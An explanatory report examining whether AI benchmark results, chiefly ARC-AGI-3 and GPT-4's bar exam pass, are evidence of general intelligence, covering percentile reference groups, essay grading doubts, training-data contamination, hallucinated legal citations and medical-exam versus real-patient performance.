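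Tests in other formats can help separate these explanations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has models play the same board game ten times and measures how much they improve. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially, and they now learn almost as much from practice as people do, according to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. This supports the view that the newest models are better learners in general. However, all three came out after GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, which hints that learning a short puzzle game and getting better at a longer game through repeated play are partly separate abilities.

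### What a perfect score establishes

OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, and repeated its position from the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not prove AGI. As a reason, it cited the games' tightly bounded format and their deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite way to win.

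Many things that people learn are unlike these games. A new shop manager has to deal with unpredictable customers and suppliers who may lie. Success may take months to judge, and the manager can't start over after a bad decision. The games were also meant to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, so they don't test whether learning builds up over weeks. The adapter preserves a model's reasoning during a game, but this is not the lasting memory that Hendrycks and colleagues test after two days.

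Within those limits, the result is strong evidence that language models can learn new tasks from few examples. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games from a small amount of experience, usually less than successful human players needed. Heavy practice on similar games may partly explain this, but people also come to a maze game with years of experience of games and mazes.

### Whether the target keeps moving

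Models have failed each ARC test at first and then caught up, and ARC Prize has followed with a harder one. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) announced o3's breakthrough on the first benchmark and said that the second would be harder for AI. Critics can reasonably ask whether any score would be enough to show general intelligence.

ARC Prize says the series measures the gap between current AI and human-level AGI, which the technical report calls "definitionally a moving target". It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system that can't learn simple games doesn't meet this definition, but one that can learn them may still be unable to learn other skills that people can learn. It is therefore consistent to treat failure as proof that AGI has not arrived without treating success as proof that it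 has.

This defence works only if the failures were real. In April 2026, ARC Prize wrote "We do not yet have AGI" and presented its human data as the evidence. OpenAI's July experiment showed that part of the gap between human and model scores came from a harness that kept discarding the model's reasoning. Without that handicap, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, still 9.7 points below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester. That gap is much smaller than the earlier one between 100% for humans and less than 1% for models.

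ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for current AI, so AI scores on a new benchmark start low almost by design. A low score at launch shows that a weakness exists, but it does not measure how common such weaknesses are. A better sign of progress would be how hard it has become to find them, and Morris and colleagues suggest testing for generality in the same way.

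ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to launch in the first quarter of 2027, may change the rules in a more important way. Faisal reports that it will test the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. In September ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. Untrained members of the public could solve every task in the first three benchmarks, which was a good answer to the charge of moving the target. That answer still holds if ARC-AGI-4 keeps the same requirement, but if its tasks require inventions that most people could not produce, a model could fail it and still learn as well as an ordinary person.

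## What GPT-4 scored on the bar exam

The bar exam requires far more prior knowledge than the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require almost none. Applicants typically spend seven years in higher education before taking it, and most also pay for a preparation course. GPT-4's pass in March 2023 therefore attracted wide attention, especially because OpenAI put the score around the top 10% of test takers. The pass still stands, but the ranking is relative to an unusually weak group of candidates.

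### The exam and its pass marks

The Uniform Bar Exam (UBE) is a standard licensing exam that many US states use. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes it, and each state chooses its own pass mark. The last column of the table shows the points that Katz, Bommarito and colleagues awarded GPT-4 in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024).

| Part | Content | Time | Points available | GPT-4 |
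|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 | 157 |
| Multistate Essay Examination | 6 essays on points of law | 3 hours | 120 | 84 |
| Multistate Performance Test | 2 practical writing tasks | 3 hours | 80 | 56 |
| Total | | 12 hours | 400 | 297 |

The essays test law that candidates have memorized. In the performance test, candidates are given the law and a file of facts, and they write a document such as a memo to a senior lawyer. In one task from July 2022, they had to work out whether the law of "Franklin" or "Columbia", both fictional states, governed the annulment of a marriage.

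Pass marks range from 260 points in states such as Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona. New York requires 266, and 270 is enough almost everywhere. Candidates generally don't need a minimum score on each part, so they can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers. About one in five people fail on their first attempt.

### How GPT-4 took the exam

Katz and colleagues tested an early version of GPT-4 with OpenAI's help. Two of the four authors worked at Casetext, a legal technology company. For the multiple-choice part, the team used a full-length practice exam of official questions from past exams. The prompt included no worked examples and told the model to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its three best choices, sometimes with reasons.

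GPT-4 got 75.7% of the questions right, compared with an average of 68% for people. It did best in contracts (88.1%) and worst in civil procedure (61.1%), and it fell below the human average in constitutional law and torts.

The written questions came from the July 2022 exam. Katz and colleagues split each one into its subquestions, reworded these lightly and gave them to the model one at a time, because it then wrote more detailed answers. This made the task somewhat easier than it is for people, who have to organize the whole answer themselves. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, then agreed on grades by comparing the model's answers with good answers from real candidates.

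GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tasks, and most states treat a 4 as a pass. Its mistakes included miscalculating how to divide the assets of an invalid trust. The authors had expected GPT-4 to find the performance tasks harder, because candidates must ignore real law and use only the law supplied, but it largely managed this.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the total as 298. The extra point comes from the multiple-choice part, where OpenAI's total implies a score of 158 instead of 157. OpenAI did not train the model specifically for exams, and Katz and colleagues report that OpenAI's contamination check found none of their questions in the training data.

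### Where the top 10% came from

OpenAI said that GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile on the bar exam and that its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored at about the 10th, with 213 points. It cited no source for either percentile. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for a source.

The NCBE does not publish percentiles for the UBE. The most prominent unofficial estimates use charts from Illinois, which published percentiles for its own, similar exam until 2019. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, which fits OpenAI's claim. But on the July 2018 chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

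The February and July charts differ because different groups take the exam. Most law graduates take it in July, and many of those who fail try again the following February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters tend to score lower, so the same score ranks higher in February. The median was about 264 points on the February chart and 282 on the July one.

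February candidates still score low. Their average multiple-choice score in 2026 was 131.2 (NCBE, 2026), compared with the 143.8 that Martínez uses for first-time takers. Only 41% of February candidates in Illinois passed (ABA Journal, 2026).

### Changing the reference group

Even the July figure includes repeaters, who make up about 23% of July candidates nationally. To compare GPT-4 with first-time takers alone, Martínez had to estimate how their scores are distributed, because no chart covers them. He assumed a bell curve with an average of 287.6, twice the average multiple-choice score. He then worked out the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate:

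$$\sigma = \frac{x - \mu}{z}$$

Here $x$ is the pass mark and $\mu$ is the average score. The fail rate determines $z$, the number of standard deviations the pass mark is from the average, which is negative when the pass mark is below the average. Martínez's percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is about 10 points above average, or 0.3 standard deviations, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

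Martínez also compared GPT-4 with people who passed, meaning those who scored at least 270. Out of every 100 first-time takers, about 31 score below 270 and 62 score below GPT-4's 298. So about 31 of the 69 who pass score lower than GPT-4, which puts it at the 45th percentile of that group. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but its results give the 45th, which fits the other numbers.

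| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Each row compares the same GPT-4 answers with a different group of test takers. On this one exam, GPT-4 would rate as Expert under Morris and colleagues' levels when compared with February takers, Competent when compared with first-time takers, and below Competent when compared with those who passed. Their rule is to compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so those who passed are the closest match.

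Comparing GPT-4 with people who passed also has a weakness, because passing candidates gain little from a higher score. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports that Martínez likened the exam to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile, which gives someone training for it little reason to run much faster. A rank among people who passed therefore partly reflects how much extra studying they chose to do. The separate figures for multiple choice and essays are also rougher than the overall one, because Martínez had to treat anyone who scored below 135 on a part as having failed the exam.

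GPT-4's score also depends on the prompt. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times with prompts like the original ones and got 75.6%, almost exactly the published result. GPT-4 got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% with worked examples and the best of the original settings. Among people who passed, those two scores would be at the 48th and 82nd percentiles, so the prompt can change the ranking about as much as the choice of reference group.

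### Doubts about the essay grades

The multiple-choice score is reliable because a computer can check it against an answer key. The essay score of 140 out of 200 is much less certain. Official graders train for the job and follow detailed guidelines for each question. To make sure they apply the same standard, they also grade 30 anonymous sample essays. Martínez points out that Katz and colleagues reported no formal rubric or training in bar exam grading, and knew at first which answers came from the model. They compared its essays with "good" answers published by Maryland, but Maryland doesn't disclose those answers' scores.

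The conversion to points is another problem. An average of 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and Katz and colleagues' figures of 84 and 56, which total 140, are also 70% of the points available. On the real exam, officials adjust the written scores to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores, so a 4.2 could be worth more or less than 140 points, depending on how well other candidates wrote.

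GPT-4's results on other writing tests suggest that its bar essay grade may have been generous. OpenAI placed it at about the 54th percentile for writing on the Graduate Record Examination, a test for postgraduate applicants, and between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature. It did no better than GPT-3.5 on either. But these exams reward different kinds of writing from bar essays, which depend heavily on knowing the law.

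Small grading errors would affect GPT-4's ranking. Martínez calculates that if its essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time takers, and to below the 5th among those who passed.

Martínez first posted his critique in May 2023. In the version of their paper published in April 2024, Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official grading process. They say they debated each essay grade and tried to be conservative, and that colleagues who read a selection of the answers graded them at least as highly. They also published all the answers for readers to judge. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that GPT-4 passed, but it doesn't establish GPT-4's percentile.

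GPT-4's pass does not depend on precise essay grades. With 158 points from multiple choice, it needed only 112 of the 200 written points to reach 270. A score below that would put its writing in roughly the bottom 4% of first-time takers. Martínez accepts that the grades would have to be wildly wrong for GPT-4 to have failed, and he considers its improvement over GPT-3.5 impressive.

### Later models

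Newer models have scored well above GPT-4 on multiple-choice bar questions. In March 2026, Descrybe (2026), a company that sells legal AI, gave 200 multistate bar questions to Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2. Each missed between 13 and 23, so they got roughly 88% to 94% right. Descrybe ran the test to promote its own product, so it had no reason to overstate these competitors' scores.

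In a May 2026 report, the NCBE announced that a redesigned American bar exam, the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, was ready to launch. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, cites the report. Scores on the new exam won't be directly comparable with GPT-4's 298.

In Japan, even fairly small models now pass the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) reports a score of 96 on the 2024 exam, just above the pass mark of 93. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports that a system built on an open model with 27 billion parameters scored 120 on the 2025 exam, where the pass mark was 81 and successful candidates averaged 110.6. The system could look up statutes, which helps explain why it earned 87% of the points in civil law across two years of exams but only 49% in constitutional law, where answers depend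 more on past cases. Japan also requires at least 40% in each subject, so the system came closer to failing than its total suggests.

Models have done worse on written exams than on multiple-choice ones. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on four multiple-choice law exams in India. Gemini also took written papers from the exam for lawyers who want to file cases in the Supreme Court. All five graders gave its answers a lower total than the human answers, by 9 to 50 marks. GPT-4 also did better on multiple choice than on writing.

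By 2026 some models were also doing well on writing. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that five models met the admission threshold for Taiwan's bar exam, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 came close to the average score of successful candidates. However, AI systems graded the answers, and the benchmark left out the exam's Chinese essay.

In November, *GPBam* (2026) tested 32 models on full legal opinions in German public law, using a scale on which the reference solution scores 100. Claude Opus 5 scored 76, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67, and no other model reached 44. An expert's answer to a different question scored zero, so good legal style alone was not enough to earn these marks.

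In a Stanford study, 16 law professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then compared their colleagues' answers with those of AI models. They preferred the AI answers in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). The professors did not know who had written the answers, which avoided one of the weaknesses in the grading of GPT-4's bar exam essays.

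Progress on law school exams may be slower. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that professors at the University of Maryland graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students and gave it marks from A+ to B. A year later, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5, which did not do noticeably better. The top of the grading scale can't fully explain this, because a B leaves room for improvement.

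GPT-4 also passed medical licensing exams. It exceeded the pass mark on the US exam in 2023, according to a study by Nori and colleagues cited in *Comparing and assessing four AI chatbots' competence in economics*. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* reports that GPT-4 got 85% of the questions right on three written German exams, where the pass mark was 60% and medical students averaged 76%.

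## Why an exam pass does not carry over to general ability

Someone who treats GPT-4's pass as evidence of general intelligence is probably reasoning along these lines:

1. GPT-4 passed the bar exam.
2. Passing the bar exam takes close reading, sound reasoning and the ability to learn a large body of law.
3. Anyone with those abilities can also do many other kinds of intellectual work and learn new ones.
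4. Therefore GPT-4 has general ability.

A law firm that hires someone who has just passed the bar assumes that the new lawyer can also remember a client's name, learn the filing system and notice when a witness is upset. The exam tests none of these things, but the assumption is nearly always right. The same assumption is less safe for a language model, which may pass without using the abilities a person would need, or may have those abilities but lack others that usually accompany them in people.

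No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* argues that a test score means nothing by itself and matters for what someone can infer from it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure (the "construct") in the people or systems taking it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that validity is a property of an interpretation of the scores, not of the test itself. The same exam can therefore be valid for law graduates but not for language models.

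The psychologist Samuel Messick described two main threats to construct validity. A test may leave out part of the ability, as a driving test held entirely in a car park would. Its scores may also depend on something other than the ability, as when an instructor has told some candidates the route beforehand. AI researchers often don't check for either problem. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a review of 445 AI benchmarks, only 53.4% of which had any evidence of construct validity.

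### Abilities that go together in people

A single general factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in people's scores across a set of mental tests, according to Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). An examiner can therefore test a few of a person's abilities and make a fair guess about the rest.

Other abilities also go together, but correlations don't show this because practically everyone has them. Any adult who can study law can also remember on Thursday what somebody explained on Tuesday, so bar examiners have no reason to test for it. GPT-4 lacked this ability, scoring zero for memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, but still passed the bar exam.

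*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls the underlying problem population mismatch. Designers calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, that doesn't include language models. A model still gets a score, but nobody knows what that score predicts until researchers have checked whether scores predict the same things for models as they do for people.

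### Whether they go together in AI models

Early studies have found that models' scores on different tests correlate even more closely than people's do. Ilić and Gignac, Zhu, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* each calculated how much of the variance in models' scores a single factor explains. Their statistical methods differ slightly, and Zhu counts the same model at two reasoning settings as two entries.

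| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Epoch AI finds much the same in its own collection of benchmarks. If we rank models by their scores on each benchmark, the median correlation between two rankings is 0.73, and 0.68 when the benchmarks come from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. These figures seem to support the exam argument. If a model that does better on one test tends to do better on others, its bar exam score should predict a good deal about its other abilities.

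One reason for caution is that the studies mix old and new models, and small and large ones. If we gave children aged 5 to 15 a reading test and a high-jump contest, the results would correlate strongly because older children are better at both. Release date accounts for about half the variation in Zhu's leading factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the common variance by about 15 percentage points, and lowered the 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* to 77%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects model size. But a strong common factor remains after adjusting for date, so the mix of ages is only part of the explanation.

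Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" because the tests were too alike, and a general intelligence should also appear on spatial tasks. These correlations can reveal little about an ability that no model has. If every model scores zero for remembering last week's conversation, those scores cannot correlate with anything. A correlation between two tests means that models that do better on one tend to do better on the other, but all of them could still be bad at the second.

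Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and the scores rise together only because customers want all of the abilities and developers pay for all of them. An exam pass would be good evidence about untested tasks in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would mostly be evidence about other tasks that developers had worked on.

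Epoch AI found a weak hint that we are in the contingent world. After it removed the general factor, a second pattern separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. They were unusually good at carrying out tasks on computers but unexceptional at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic had chosen to work on. The pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong evidence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the leading factor's share fell from 92% to 64% once reasoning models arrived, but the later figure is based on only four models. Nobody yet knows whether we are in the contingent world or the deep one, and the exam argument works only in the deep one.

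### Questions the model has seen before

A candidate who has seen the questions beforehand can pass without the abilities the exam is meant to test. The engineer Horace He looked for this in GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, by giving it easy problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

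Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, report in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it could also produce a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, though the round number was off by one. It had no internet access, so it must have memorized the link.

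These tests were small and informal, but a change from regular success to total failure within a week is hard to explain any other way. They do not show that OpenAI's published coding score was inflated, because OpenAI used recent problems and reported that GPT-4 did badly on them. Narayanan and Kapoor could not run the same test on most of the professional exams because they had no clean way to sort the questions by date.

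GPT-4's bar exam result is harder for critics to attribute to memorization. The essay questions came from July 2022, ten months after the end of GPT-4's training data, so the model could not have memorized the answers. The multiple-choice questions came from earlier exams. OpenAI found none of them in the training data, but it searched only for exact matches to three random 50-character strings from each question. That search could miss a copy with different names and numbers.

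Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such a check misses. They searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. At least 76% of the Codeforces problems in one benchmark had a semantic duplicate. The check used for GPT-4 caught only 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

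The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had not trained on. It did not improve on a separate benchmark of detective stories, but this comparison is weak because its answers there were close to random guesses to begin with. When duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training examples, which the researchers estimate is the natural rate, accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

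Even a new exam is therefore not a complete safeguard. A model trained on thousands of old bar questions may have become good at bar questions, including new ones, without becoming much better at anything else. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls this distributional contamination and treats it as a failure of construct validity, since hiding the test questions does not prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that any two bar questions are more alike than either is to the problems lawyers deal with at work.

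Comparing scores from before and after the training cutoff is also an unreliable test for memorization. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models did slightly better on questions from papers published after their training ended. But when the researchers blanked out words in the abstracts of the same papers and asked models to fill them in, most scores fell after the cutoff. Rewording programming problems without changing their solutions also removed a drop that GPT-4 had shown on the originals. A sudden drop therefore suggests memorization, but a model may have memorized material even if its scores don't drop.

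That limits what we can conclude from *InteractBench* (2026), which found no sudden drop on later programming problems in six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Other evidence shows that models still memorize test material directly. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model tested could reproduce some of the official solutions or problem descriptions. Given only a problem's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a description of the problem and the exact code change. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

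Contamination alone is a poor explanation of GPT-4's bar exam result, because memorized answers can't account for the essays, which earned nearly half of its points. It is much harder to rule out that GPT-4 did well because its training data included many similar questions.

### What one exam leaves out

An exam samples one domain. Even if GPT-4 had earned every point on the bar exam legitimately and by reasoning as a person would, its score would not have measured how well it handles music, maps or photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 only 27% overall and zero in four of their ten domains, so the gaps can be large.

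GPT-4 passed exams in medicine and many school subjects, which is good evidence of broad knowledge. But nearly all of these exams share a format. The question contains everything the candidate needs, an examiner already knows what a good answer looks like, and the candidate finishes within hours. Adding more exams in this format would still not test abilities that only matter over weeks, or when nobody has stated the problem clearly.

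The bar exam leaves out much of legal work too. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that it overemphasizes subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and underemphasizes practical skills. Alexander notes that it doesn't test the law of any particular state. Martínez told Alexander that GPT-4's weak performance on the essays matters because that section is closer to a lawyer's daily work than the rest of the exam is.

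### Medical exams and real patients

The best evidence on how exam scores relate to practice comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomized trial run at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Each participant imagined having the symptoms, chose one of five responses ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed conditions that might be the cause. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches.

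| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher.

The models' knowledge was lost at several points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of them, partly because users left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Users also did not include many of the correct suggestions in their final answers, perhaps because two-thirds of the conditions the models suggested were wrong. The models sometimes gave inconsistent advice. When two users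 described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same medical conditions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people, but their exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Replacing the human users with simulated ones did not solve the problem, because the simulated users did better than real people and their results barely predicted those of real users.

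The models aren't to blame for the whole gap, since some users ignored good advice. But doctors also see patients who don't know which symptoms matter, and part of their job is to draw out the missing facts. An exam question supplies those facts in advance. The trial ran from August to October 2024. Newer models may be better at asking questions, but we couldn't tell that from their higher exam scores.

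### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have had a different problem with language models, which sometimes hallucinate, or present invented information as fact. In 2023 a federal judge in New York penalized two lawyers whose brief relied on court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. In December 2025 it held an estimated 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026 the total had passed 2,000, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Most of these cases involve people representing themselves.

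These numbers are counts, not error rates, so they could rise even as models became more accurate, because more people were using the models. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students with summer jobs at firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges have also had more reason to look for invented cases.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found that specialized legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. Those tools may have improved since then. In the Stanford study, however, law professors preferred AI answers about contract law to their colleagues' answers three times out of four. A model can evidently explain the law well and still be unreliable about its sources.

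The bar exam does little to reveal whether a candidate would invent a case they can't remember. In the multiple-choice part, candidates pick from four printed answers, so they can't make one up, and a lucky guess earns the same mark as knowing the answer. A lawyer who can't remember a case usually realizes this and looks it up. Burnell and colleagues count this awareness of what one knows as part of metacognition, one of the areas in which they found existing benchmarks lacking.

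### Stored skill and new learning

An exam result shows that a candidate has a skill, but not how much practice it took to acquire. For people, we know that practice was limited. A 25-year-old taking a law exam has had at most 25 years to learn everything they know, and has spent only a few of them studying law. Passing is therefore indirect evidence that the person learns fairly efficiently.

GPT-4 passed without any such limit. OpenAI has not published its training data, but even the earlier GPT-3 trained on far more text than any person encounters. A model trained on a single set of law textbooks could get the same exam result as one trained on every legal document and practice question on the internet, just as the two parcel sorters reached the same skill after very different amounts of practice.

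A definition of general intelligence that requires learning from few examples needs evidence of how many examples the system learned from, and an exam doesn't provide it. This objection holds even if practising with past exam papers is fair. People do it too, and few of us would say that a lawyer who did so had cheated.

The bar exam's performance test is a partial exception. It supplies the law of a fictional state, so GPT-4's passing grade on it is some evidence of in-context learning. But these fictional laws closely resemble real American law, so a model that knows the real law has little left to learn. A test built on a legal system unlike any real one would provide better evidence, and would be closer to the ARC-AGI games than to the rest of the bar exam.

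### How much a pass should change our minds

GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but this doesn't prove that it is an AGI, even if an AGI would pass too. Some people argue that it does, a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. Rain makes the street wet, but so does a burst pipe, so a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained.

Chess is the best-known example in AI. Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching enormous numbers of positions and evaluating them with rules written for chess, though many people had expected a machine to need something like general intelligence to win. People could have predicted from this method, but not from the match result alone, that the machine would be useless outside chess.

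A pass can still be evidence for general ability even though it doesn't prove it. Bayes' theorem gives the strength of the evidence. If *G* means that a system is general, then

$$P(G \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(\text{pass} \mid G)\,P(G) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that before the exam we think there is a 10% chance that a system is general. A general system would pass 95% of the time, but a non-general one that had read most of the internet would pass 90% of the time. The probability that the system is general after a pass is then

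$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.095}{0.905} \approx 10.5\%$$

The pass barely changes the probability of broad ability. If the pass rates were instead 90% and 10%, as they might be for people with and without broad ability, the same pass would raise that probability to 50%.

| General systems pass | Non-general systems pass | Probability of *G* after a pass | Probability of *G* after a fail |
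|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |

The strength of a pass as evidence depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, so passing an exam that most people fail is weak evidence if non-general systems find it easy. At the rates in the first row, a fail is more informative than a pass, since it nearly halves the probability. Ten passes at those rates would raise the probability only to about 16%, even if each exam were independent evidence, which exams with the same format are not. At the rates in the second row, two independent passes would be enough to reach 90%.

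Nobody can measure the real pass rates for general and non-general systems, because that would require a separate way of deciding which systems are general. But the pass rate for non-general systems seems high. GPT-4 passed while failing completely at several abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues consider essential. A model with 27 billion parameters and access to the statutes passed the multiple-choice part of Japan's bar exam, and few people would call that system an AGI.

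### What exam results do show

Exam results can still help someone choose between two models. GPT-3.5 failed the bar exam and GPT-4 passed it, and GPT-4 was also better at most other things. Zhu's data include four benchmarks that imitate paid work or tasks with many steps, and models' scores on these correlate with their academic test scores almost as strongly as with each other. But a better exam result doesn't establish that a model has reached any particular level outside the exam. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which a language model diagnosed cases better alone than doctors did with its help, so poor results in practice don't always mean that the model lacks the knowledge.

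Defenders of machines sometimes complain that sceptics keep changing the standard. Chess was supposed to require intelligence until a computer won at it, and then the same happened with professional exams. Sometimes the change is justified. In 2015 it was reasonable to think that only a very general system could pass a bar exam, or, in the example's terms, that the pass rate for non-general systems was low. GPT-4 then passed and turned out to have glaring weaknesses, which was a reason to raise the estimate of that rate and treat later passes as weaker evidence. The complaint is fair against a sceptic who discounts every success after the fact and never names a result that would count.

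A claim of general ability is a prediction about tasks that nobody has tried yet, and how a system solves familiar tasks is often the best guide we have to how well it will do on new ones. But if a firm only wants contracts reviewed and a system reviews them reliably, the firm doesn't need to know whether the system reasons as a lawyer would.

The strongest evidence that models do more than memorize comes from outside exams. Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol have solved long-standing problems in mathematics, which had no known answers to memorize. A critic who said in 2023 that language models only repeat what they have read can't say that about these models. But someone can accept the proofs and still doubt that the models' abilities are broad, or think that they needed far too much training.

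## Paid work as the criterion

Some researchers avoid the question of what a test score means by asking whether a machine can do people's jobs. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (*AI Magazine*, 2005), the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test". A machine passes if it can acceptably do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the fraction of jobs it can do measures its progress. Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could educate for any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program for each job. However, the fraction doesn't distinguish between these approaches, because either could cover the same jobs.

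The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

### What the Charter's wording leaves open

The Charter doesn't specify how autonomous a system must be to count as "highly autonomous". A system that drafts contracts for a lawyer to check line by line is less autonomous than one that deals with the client on its own, and many arrangements fall in between. The plural "systems" also leaves open whether one system has to do all the work or a large collection could share it.

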